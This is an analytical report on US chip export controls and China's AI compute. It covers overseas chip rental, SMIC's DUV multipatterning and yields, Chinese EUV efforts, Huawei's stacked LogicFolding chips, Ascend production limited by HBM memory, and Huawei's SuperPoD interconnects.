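### Objections to the rule

Some of the industry's complaints are about the law. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about the legal status of past rentals "significant but contestable". The agency appears to be casting doubt on deals that companies made when its published opinions allowed them. It also put the rule into force before taking comments, which are open until 19 January 2027. The firm expects the threshold and the treatment of linked data centres to be among the main points of dispute.

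Southeast Asian countries have more to lose than most. Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, 2026, *'Sudden chill amid a boom'*). Some of those projects depend on Chinese demand, and local banks have lent heavily to them.

Beijing had already criticised the May 2026 guidance on Chinese subsidiaries abroad, which lawyers saw as little more than a clarification (Liu, 2026, *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*). The November rule takes away much more. China could respond in trade talks, where its control of rare earths gives it leverage, and the current truce ends on 10 January. Jensen Huang's general objection that export controls push Chinese customers towards Chinese chips also applies here. That is a real drawback in the long run, but Huawei can't replace a million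 rented H100e in the next few months.

### Did renting keep the gap narrow?

Alibaba and ByteDance have used data centres in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models, according to the Carnegie Endowment. ChinaTalk doubted that rented chips were much use for large training runs, because signals take time to travel between China and a distant data centre. A reader objected that this delay should not matter, and the reader seems to be right. The chips have to exchange data quickly with one another during training, but they are all in the same place. The researchers in China only need to send instructions and data and collect the results. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

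A rough calculation gives an idea of what renting was worth. Without the rented chips, China's computing power at the end of 2025 would have been about 1.8 million H100e instead of 2.8 million. The world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, so the loss is equivalent to falling further behind by:

ln(2.8 ÷ 1.8) ÷ ln(2.6) ≈ 0.46 years, or about five and a half months

The loss in capability would probably be smaller on average, because progress also comes from better algorithms. It could be larger for the leading developers, since they rent newer chips than they can legally buy, in clusters big enough for frontier training. K3 was about four to six months behind on the ECI when it came out. Without renting, China would plausibly have been several months further behind in mid-2026, but not years behind. DeepSeek's R1, which was trained on H800s that Nvidia had sold to China legally, was closer to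 the frontier in January 2025 than K3 was at its release.

The months after the February deadline will provide a better test of whether renting was important. If it was, developers that relied on it should slow down more than those that train mainly on chips in China. The comparison will be imperfect because American companies have also made distillation harder, which is part of the reason Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is late. Garcia Herrero suggests watching Malaysia's server imports, cancelled leases and the number of licences that Washington grants for Chinese tenants. The licence applications may be the most informative, since they could give the US government its first systematic record of how much Chinese companies rent.

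## How far can SMIC go without the most advanced lithography machines?

If Chinese companies can rent fewer chips abroad, they will depend more on chips from Chinese factories. Huawei doesn't disclose who makes its processors, but analysts widely believe SMIC makes its phone and AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). SMIC's best process, N+3, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips. Most of that difference comes from lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon.

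### Why fine lines need short wavelengths

A lithography machine projects a pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive material. The factory washes away part of the coating, etches the pattern into the layer underneath, and repeats the process for dozens of layers. The finest lines are in the layers that form the transistors and the wires just above them.

Engineers measure fineness by pitch, the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next. Physics limits the smallest pitch that a single exposure can print:

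smallest pitch = 2 × 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the machine can focus. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they focus through a film of water, use light of 193 nm and have an aperture of 1.35. Standard EUV machines use light of 13.5 nm and have an aperture of 0.33:

DUV: 2 × 0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 71 nm

EUV: 2 × 0.25 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 20 nm

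Factories stay some way above these limits, and the practical minimum pitch for one DUV exposure is about 80 nm. The finest wires in a 7 nm-class chip have a pitch of about 40 nm. (Names like "7 nm" no longer describe the size of anything on the chip.) TSMC and Intel both made chips of this class with DUV alone by building up a layer in several passes. Later nodes need multiple passes on more layers, and more passes per layer. EUV made those nodes practical because one EUV pass can replace several DUV passes. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines.

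### Double and quadruple patterning

The simplest way to print finer lines with DUV is to expose a layer twice, with the second set of lines falling between the first. Any misalignment between the two exposures makes the gaps uneven. If the gaps are meant to be 20 nm, a 3 nm error makes them 17 and 23 nm instead.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids this by exposing the lines only once:

1. The machine prints temporary lines at a pitch of 80 nm.
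2. The factory coats them with a thin film, which covers their tops and sides.
3. An etch removes the film from the flat surfaces and leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
4. A second etch removes the temporary lines. Two walls remain for each one, so the pitch is now 40 nm.
5. The factory etches the pattern of the walls into the layer below.
6. Further exposures cut the long parallel lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

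Quadruple patterning uses the walls from step 4 as a new set of temporary lines and repeats steps 2 to 4. A printed pitch of 128 nm becomes 64 nm and then 32 nm.

A layer that needs one exposure for its lines and two for its cuts has to go through a lithography machine three times, so the same machines finish fewer wafers. The cuts also have to line up with the walls, and small errors in the width of the temporary lines make the spacing uneven. Every added step can also spoil some dies. If 100 extra steps each ruined one die in a thousand, the factory would lose about 10 per cent of its output.

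One advantage of this method for China is that much of the additional work is etching and depositing films. Chinese toolmakers now outsell the American company KLA in equipment for those steps, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

### What the Kirin 9030 teardowns found

Outsiders first saw SMIC's N+3 process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) identified the process from a teardown of the Mate 80 Pro Max and called it "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

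SemiAnalysis' teardown laboratory later published detailed measurements of the Kirin 9030 in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). The paper compares it with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6, a process that uses some EUV. The table gives lengths in nanometres and density in millions of transistors per square millimetre. Most of the N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

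| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch (distance between transistor gates) | 63 | 57 | 57 |
| Cell height (height of a basic circuit block) | 252 | 228 | 240 |
| Pitch of lowest wires (M0) | 40 | 32.5 | 40 |
| Pitch of second layer (M1) | 42 | 38 | 57 |
| Pitch of third layer (M2) | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| Transistor density | about 93 | 113.4 | 107.7 |

SMIC has slightly exceeded the density of TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV, by patterning more aggressively and saving space in the layout. SMIC's M0 wires and its transistors' fins (the thin ridges that carry current) appear to need quadruple patterning, while TSMC's wires need only double patterning. SMIC also places electrical contacts directly on top of the transistors' active area, which N6 does not do.

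The difficulty of working without the most advanced lithography machines is visible in the chip's M0 wires. They alternate between widths of about 21.5 and 24 nm, and their trenches are noticeably narrower at the bottom than at the top.

The M0 pitch is finer than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop chips, but that does not put SMIC ahead of Intel, because these wires only make connections inside a cell and the chip also depends on the layers above them. Density also does not guarantee efficiency. Apple's low-power core is 20 per cent faster than Huawei's fastest core on integer tasks and uses 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for Huawei's. The gap is due partly to Huawei's core designs and partly to Apple's access to better manufacturing.

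TSMC's N3P process, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Epoch AI. That is almost exactly twice the density of SMIC's N+3. To match Nvidia's transistor count, Huawei has to use twice as much silicon, and larger dies tend to have lower yields.

### How yield depends on die size

A simple model of yield assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer and that one defect ruins a die:

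Y = exp(−D × A)

Y is the share of dies that work, D the number of defects per square centimetre and A the area of the die. Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres, and the newer Ascend 950 has two of about 400. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre:

665 mm²: exp(−0.2 × 6.65) ≈ 26%

400 mm²: exp(−0.2 × 4.00) ≈ 45%

A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies, of which about 21 work, enough for 10 chips. It has room for about 143 of the smaller dies, of which about 64 work, enough for 32 chips. Each smaller die holds less circuitry, but using them still yields 1.8 times as much working silicon per wafer.

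The result is very sensitive to the defect rate:

| Defects per cm² | Phone chip (140 mm²) | 400 mm² die | 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 76% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 66% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 14% | 4% |

SMIC does not publish its yields, so any figure for N+3 is a rumour or an assumption. Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for a Kirin phone chip. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, which would give yields of 35 per cent for the Ascend 950's dies and 18 per cent for dies the size of the 910C's. Real yields could be higher than these estimates, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the rest.

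Huawei's design choices suggest that SMIC needs small dies to get workable yields. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC. The 950 relies much more on SMIC, and Huawei made its dies 40 per cent smaller than the 910C's. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) also describes small dies joined by advanced packaging as China's way to reach reasonable yields and large volumes.

### How many wafers China can make

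China produces fewer than 20,000 wafers of relatively advanced chips and aims for 100,000 within one to two years, according to Nikkei sources cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). These figures are presumably monthly, as is usual in the industry. Some of the sources mention a further 500,000 by 2030. Another estimate of current capacity is 45,000 wafers a month.

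The estimates probably differ because they count different things. Nikkei's lower figure is for output, which can be well below what a factory could produce with all its machines installed and running smoothly. A count that includes 14 nm chips will be higher than one limited to 7 nm and below. Analysts also have to decide how to treat factories outside SMIC. TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%, 7nm Capacity Reportedly to Double* (2025) cites Financial Times reporting that three plants dedicated to Huawei's AI chips could together exceed SMIC's comparable output in 2025 once they are fully running. STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to its rival Hua Hong on the government's orders.

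Even the low estimate of 20,000 wafers a month would yield 7.7 million Ascend 950s a year, at 32 chips per wafer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 1.5 million Ascend chips of all kinds in 2026. A shortage of memory explains much of the difference, but the wafers also have other uses. At the same defect rate, making chips for 40 million phones a year would take about 10,000 wafers a month. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes 15 designers competing for SMIC's capacity.

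Demand for advanced chipmaking capacity in China exceeds supply. Huawei's consumer chief, Richard Yu, said in September 2026 that this capacity "remains very limited" and that phones and AI chips compete for it. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 per cent of capacity in the second quarter. For comparison, TSMC expects its 2 nm lines alone to reach 100,000 wafers a month (TechNode, *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers*, 2026).

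### Where the DUV machines will come from

The expansion targets depend on DUV machines, which China mostly imports. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that China has begun producing its own machines and is moving towards limited commercial use. The production target is five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

A rough calculation shows how little five machines would add. Suppose that one machine exposes 250 wafers an hour without stopping and that each finished wafer needs 50 immersion exposures:

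250 × 24 × 30 ÷ 50 = 3,600 finished wafers a month

On these generous assumptions, the lithography machines China makes in a year would add capacity for 18,000 wafers a month, about equal to Nikkei's figure for the country's current output. Adding 500,000 wafers a month would take about 140 machines, or 28 years of production at that rate. The 2030 target is therefore out of reach unless China imports many more machines or makes far more of its own.

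Chinese lithography machines also rely on foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that SMIC and Huawei are both testing a machine from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng with lenses from the German firm Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, so it is unclear how Yuliangsheng could get enough of them for mass production. Huawei is paying for much of the development work and persuading factories to try the machines, which could speed up progress because untested machines improve only when factories run them.

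### How much further DUV can go

SMIC can still make its circuits denser without EUV. Density rises as the gate pitch and the cell height shrink, so the measurements of N+3 allow a forecast for its successors. STEEL Team and colleagues think that a future N+4 could reach a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm:

113.4 × (57 × 228) ÷ (54 × 198) ≈ 138 million transistors per mm²

That would match TSMC's N5, which has been in production since 2020. But M2, and perhaps M1, would then need quadruple patterning too. N+5 could reach about 164 million by moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, which requires several difficult new manufacturing steps. Each shrink adds cost and leaves less room for error.

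SMIC's N+4 process will probably first appear in Huawei's AI chips in late 2028, with the Ascend 970, and TSMC plans to have its 1.6 nm-class process in production by then. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's throughout the decade.

### A Chinese EUV machine

China finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, according to Reuters sources cited in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Builds EUV Prototype Using Older ASML Components, Eyes 2028 Chipmaking* (2025). Former ASML engineers built it with parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. It generates EUV light, but as of August 2026 it had not made a working chip. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

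Optics are the main obstacle. Glass absorbs EUV light, so the machines focus it with mirrors in a vacuum. According to heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, if one of these mirrors were as big as the Earth, its largest bump would be the size of a toy car. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of some of these mirrors, and Chinese companies reportedly can't match their quality.

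The light source is another problem. In October 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated one that produces just over 15 watts and has 90 per cent Chinese components. The company needs another three to five years to turn it into a product, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML has demonstrated 1,000 watts and sees no further obstacles to using that source in its products, according to Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept*.

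The power of the light source determines how fast a lithography machine can expose wafers. ASML expects its customers to process about 330 wafers an hour on each machine by 2030, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026). If speed were proportional to power, a machine with a 15-watt source would process about five an hour. Such a machine could still be useful for research, or for a few critical layers if the state were willing to pay, but it would not produce the millions of dies a year needed for AI chips.

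The West's experience also suggests that a quick transition is unlikely. TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"* compares an earlier Chinese light source to 15-year-old Western technology and notes that the only machine ever delivered with that type of source went to a Belgian research centre in 2011. Even with ASML and Zeiss as suppliers, TSMC did not mass-produce chips with EUV until 2019. China may need less time because it knows that EUV works and has hired people who have built such machines. Even so, if it makes working chips in 2028, large-scale production would probably start only after 2030.

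A change in the export rules on DUV machines could affect SMIC sooner than a Chinese EUV machine, which could help only years from now. In October 2026, Bits&Chips covered a report calling for a blanket ban on exports of immersion DUV machines to China. Such a ban would directly threaten SMIC's expansion.

### LogicFolding

Huawei also works around the density limit by stacking dies. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two dies and bonds them face to face, joining thousands of copper pads directly. The transistors stay the same size, but more of them fit in a given area of the package. Some signals also travel a short distance between the dies instead of a long one across a single die, which saves time and power.

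The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in a Huawei phone on 7 September 2026 (Li and Ma, 2026, *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*). Huawei says the technique increased density by 54 per cent, cut power use by 41 per cent and raised the peak clock speed by 13 per cent.

*Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) describes a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which found one die apparently made on N+3 and another on the older N+2. Most of the main core's arithmetic circuits are on the upper die, and its fast memory is directly underneath. About 80,000 vertical connections pass through the lower die and take up 8 per cent of its usable area. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) points out that the lower die is mostly memory and input-output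 circuits, which raises the question of how much logic Huawei has stacked. Moving memory to the lower die still frees space for logic on the upper one, but it is a more modest achievement than stacking two full layers of logic.

Huawei's density figures are also not directly comparable with other estimates. Huawei reports 155 million transistors per square millimetre for its 2025 phone chip, but the teardown found 113.4 million. It plans to reach 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031, counting the transistors on all layers. STEEL Team and colleagues convert these targets to about 215 and 295 million on their own scale. They calculate that AMD's MI450X, an American AI chip with stacked dies, already reaches a theoretical density of 460 million in 2026.

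Stacking is much harder with large AI dies than with small phone dies. If a factory bonds dies before testing them, both must work, so the yield of the stack is the square of the yield of one die:

Phone chip: 0.70² ≈ 49%

800 mm² AI die with the same defect rate: 0.12² ≈ 1.4%

Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would avoid most of this loss, though some stacks would still fail during bonding. Heat is a separate problem, because an AI chip uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps 10 for a phone chip. Huawei plans to gain experience with several generations of phone chips before it folds an AI chip.

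China has some advantages here. Its packaging companies have decades of experience, and the memory maker YMTC already bonds wafers this way. China can still buy most of the necessary bonding equipment because the export controls do not cover it. But the controls cover some of the tools for making vertical connections, which Huawei would need for stacks of three or more layers. If Washington extended the controls to bonding equipment, Huawei would have to rely on Chinese substitutes that are only now appearing.

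LogicFolding does not relieve the shortage of wafers, because a two-layer chip needs roughly twice as much silicon as a flat chip with the same footprint. That silicon has to come from the same crowded production lines, so the technique helps most if SMIC's capacity grows a lot in the meantime.

The first folded AI chip, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030. Nvidia's Feynman chips, expected in 2028, will reportedly also stack their dies. If both layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, the chips will have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 137 million for that year's unfolded Ascend.

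## Can Huawei make enough AI chips to replace Nvidia's?

Huawei is already replacing Nvidia in China. It and a smaller designer, Cambricon, are set to dominate the Chinese market for AI servers, as Deng reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026). Matching the computing power Nvidia supplies to the rest of the world is much harder. Epoch AI estimates that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4 per cent of the combined computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has about a seventh of the computing power. For now, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many it can make.

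### How Huawei's chips compare with Nvidia's

The Ascend 950, the successor to the 910C, comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's input, and for recommending products and videos. The 950DT is for decode, the stage in which the model writes its answer, and for training. Huawei's rotating chairman announced most of the Ascend figures below in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025).

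| Chip | 8-bit speed (petaflops) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C (2025) | 0.78 at 16 bits | – | 128 | 3.2 |
| Ascend 950PR (early 2026) | 1 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 |
| Ascend 950DT (late 2026) | 1 | 2 | 144 | 4 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 2 | – | 80 | 3.35 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | about 5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 |

The table gives the 910C's 16-bit speed because the chip does not natively support the usual 8-bit format. For comparison, the H100 reaches 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The 950DT has slightly faster memory than the H100 but half its arithmetic speed. The B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic, but its memory is only twice as fast.

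Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's 950DT, and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. But by September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, up 20 to 50 per cent from two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At the new price, the B300 provides more than six times as much arithmetic per dollar and nearly twice as much bandwidth.

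However, Chinese buyers cannot legally get a B300 for $40,000. Grey-market sellers were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server in November, or about $425,000 per chip if it held the usual eight. For a company that can't rent chips abroad, the Ascend is much better value even after the price rise.

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips with each generation. In September 2026, it moved the training version of the Ascend 960, the 960DT, from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year (杨 (2026), in *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*). Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead in 4-bit arithmetic per chip to reach 17.5-fold in 2027, when Nvidia's 35-petaflop Rubin would compete with the 2-petaflop Ascend 950. The 960DT should reach 4 petaflops, which would cut that lead to less than ninefold. Even so, Epoch AI thinks the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a chip from late 2024, will be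 the 970 in late 2028.

### How many chips Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI estimated production from the memory Huawei can get, because each type of chip needs a different kind of memory. The last two columns below use Epoch's conversion rates, which count an Ascend 950 as 0.51 of an H100, based on 8-bit speed, and a 910C as 0.79, based on 16-bit speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
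|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Substitute for HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

Nvidia should ship about 5.9 million chips in the same year, mostly from the B300's family and the newer Rubin, worth 23 million H100e:

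880,000 ÷ 23 million ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's share could be as high as 6 per cent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to The Wall Street Journal. The conversion to H100e is less certain. If the 910C had to run 8-bit work at its 16-bit speed, it would count as 0.39 of an H100, and Huawei's total would fall to about 710,000 H100e.

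Huawei got round part of the memory shortage by making chips that do without HBM. In an earlier forecast for SemiAnalysis, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 chips. They predicted that without smuggled memory it would make fewer in 2026, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to that. But SemiAnalysis expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, while Epoch AI thinks some was left for 2026. The forecast also did not include the 750,000 950PRs, which are the chips without HBM. SemiAnalysis had considered such chips but thought their memory unsuitable for leading language models.

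Epoch AI's figure also raises the low estimate of China's total computing power at the end of 2026, excluding rented chips, from 2.2 million to about 2.9 million H100e. The original estimate used Erich Grunewald's forecast of about 200,000 H100e from Huawei's domestic production.

But only the 910Cs and 950DTs are well suited to training, and together they total about 500,000 H100e. Even if one Chinese developer received all of them, they would give it less computing power than SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

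### Why memory limits production

Before the HBM controls of December 2024 took full effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign memory. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline for full compliance, according to Patel and colleagues. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent went to Huawei and that each stack holds 16 GB. It also assumes that 80 per cent of assembled packages work:

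Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB

Used by the end of 2025: (300,000 × 64 GB + 610,000 × 128 GB) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

Left for 2026: 45 million GB × 0.8 ÷ 128 GB ≈ 280,000 chips

The second line covers 300,000 of the older 910B and 610,000 of the 910C. HBM smuggled in 2025 saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips, bringing the total to 430,000. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. The chips that use it provide nearly two fifths of Huawei's computing power for the year, and Huawei will need another source of memory to replace them in 2027.

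The main Chinese source is CXMT, the country's largest memory maker. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate how many wafers a month it devotes to HBM:

| End of year | CXMT's HBM wafers a month |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

The increase would raise CXMT's share of the world's HBM wafers from 1 per cent to 12 per cent. A smaller company, XMC, also makes HBM. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much as CXMT, and that Huawei gets all of XMC's output and 75 per cent of CXMT's.

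Most of the HBM that CXMT starts to make never becomes a working stack. An HBM stack consists of thin memory dies on top of one another, and the dies can crack, warp or bond badly. Wang and colleagues think that about 35 per cent of CXMT's dies pass their tests and that 70 per cent of eight-layer stacks survive assembly:

0.35 × 0.70 ≈ 25%

Taller stacks are harder to make. If every layer carries the same risk, only about 59 per cent of 12-layer stacks would survive, and the overall yield would fall to 20 per cent. The full 144 GB version of the 950DT needs 12-layer stacks, but Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will mostly make a 96 GB version with eight layers. The same amount of memory would supply a third fewer chips of the 144 GB version.

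CXMT also has little commercial reason to hurry. Ordinary memory is in short supply worldwide and currently earns higher margins than CXMT's HBM. CXMT gets more than three times as many bits from a wafer when it makes ordinary memory instead of HBM. The prospectus for its stock market listing does not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues expect the government to push the company towards HBM anyway, and their forecast allows for this.

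Reports from November suggest that the increase has been slow. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei was shipping memory from a source it did not name. Either Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is too high, or CXMT is supplying Huawei without disclosing it.

The Ascend 960DT may depend even more on foreign memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes a report in The Information that Huawei has told some customers the chip will run largely on HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. US rules bar both companies from selling this memory to China, and both say they comply. The report relies on anonymous sources and gives no volumes.

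A broker quoted in the same report said that one unit of HBM3E, a recent generation, cost several hundred dollars in China a year ago and now costs about $4,000. Huawei originally planned to give the 960 288 GB of memory, twice as much as the 950DT. If a unit is a 36 GB stack, each 960 would need eight, which would cost about $32,000, nearly as much as a complete 950DT does now.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory used in phones, because in what appears to be a picture of the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. CXMT makes LPDDR in large quantities. The 950PR has only half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, but bandwidth matters less for prefill than for decode.

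### From 2026 to 2030

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. This leaves out the 950PR, the stockpile and smuggled memory, so Huawei's output for 2026 falls to about 120,000 H100e and Nvidia's lead grows from about 26-fold to nearly 200-fold. That lead is the product of two others, in the amount of usable HBM and in how much computing power each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

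| Nvidia's lead over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73× | 11× |
| Computing power per GB | 2.7× | 9× |
| Total computing power | about 200× | about 100× |

China's memory supply catches up quickly in this forecast, but Nvidia's faster chips offset much of the gain. Huawei would make the equivalent of just under a million H100s in 2028, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges most favourable to Huawei, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much computing power.

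The ninefold figure for 2028 is uncertain because it depends on Nvidia's plans. Epoch AI assumes Nvidia's main chip that year, the Rubin Ultra, will have 256 GB of memory. Nvidia originally planned about 1 TB, and is now reportedly considering as little as 192 GB because memory is so scarce. At 1 TB per chip, the same supply of HBM would be enough for only a quarter as many chips. The memory shortage that hurts Huawei has therefore also pushed Nvidia to get more computing power from each gigabyte.

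Huawei could also get more computing power from a given supply of HBM, but its roadmap doesn't include such a change. The 960 has twice the computing power of the 950DT, but also twice the memory. Releasing it nine months earlier therefore does little to raise total output while memory is the limit. Using less memory per chip would require more logic dies, and SMIC might then become the bottleneck.

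Smuggling HBM would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply in 2028, its output would rise to 11 million H100e, about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers that much smuggling implausible and estimates that it would cost more than $40 billion, assuming $15 per gigabyte. At November's reported price of $4,000 for a 36 GB stack, it would cost nearly $300 billion.

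Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 assumes that China starts 2 million memory wafers a month, compared with some analysts' forecast of 1.4 million, and uses 30 per cent of them for HBM:

2 million × 0.30 = 600,000 HBM wafers a month

This is about 18 times the level expected at the end of 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that the Ascend 980 continues the pattern of doubling performance. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That is 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia should make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably have grown by 2030.

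In the optimistic case, Huawei would add seven to ten times as much computing power in one year as all of China had at the end of 2025, not counting rented chips. A Chinese developer could then train models far larger than today's without any American chips, though its American rivals would probably be training even larger ones.

### Linking more chips together

Huawei tries to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them into one system, which it calls a SuperPoD. Nvidia's standard system, the NVL72, connects 72 chips.

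| System | Chips | One-way link speed per chip (TB/s) | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.4 | In use |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | up to 8,192 | 1.0 | Late 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960E | up to 4,096 | – | Launched September 2026 |
| Huawei Atlas 960 | up to 15,488 | 1.1 | Planned for late 2027 |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 | In use |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 | Late 2026 |
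| Nvidia NVL576 (Rubin Ultra) | 576 | 1.8 | 2028 |

Xu said that a full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin system. It would also have 114 times as many chips, so Huawei's own comparison implies that a Rubin chip is about 17 times as powerful as one of Huawei's. This is close to Epoch AI's figure of 17.5.

Customers may be using smaller systems than the largest ones Huawei has announced. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 Ascend 910C systems are in use. If each has the full 384 chips, they contain more than 384,000 in total. Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) lists a maximum of 1,024 chips for the Atlas 950, compared with 8,192 in the full design. The full design consists of eight blocks of 1,024, so Huawei may so far be selling single blocks.

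In an NVL72, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed simultaneously. Huawei achieves this with 384 chips but not with thousands. A large SuperPoD instead groups 64 chips into a rack, 16 racks into a block and eight blocks into the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct connections, while data for distant chips passes through several shared links that can become congested. The 1 TB/s in the table is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network, and a distant chip may receive it much more slowly. Huawei does not publish the figures outsiders would need to judge how much this matters.

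Mixture-of-experts models suit these systems well. These models divide many of their parameters among "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. In a system with thousands of chips, each chip can hold fewer experts, which makes up for its low speed. The chips exchange many very small messages, so the bandwidth of each link matters less than how many messages a chip can handle. The software must still place the experts so that most messages travel a short distance. Work that regularly moves large amounts of data across the whole system benefits much less.

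The connections also take up space and use power. A full Atlas 950 fills 160 cabinets, and a fifth of them hold only networking equipment. For the Atlas 960E, Huawei (2026) developed optical parts that replace 48,000 conventional modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. Nvidia avoids most of this overhead by using short copper cables inside each rack. More parts also mean more failures, though Huawei says the new optics double the time a system runs without a fault.

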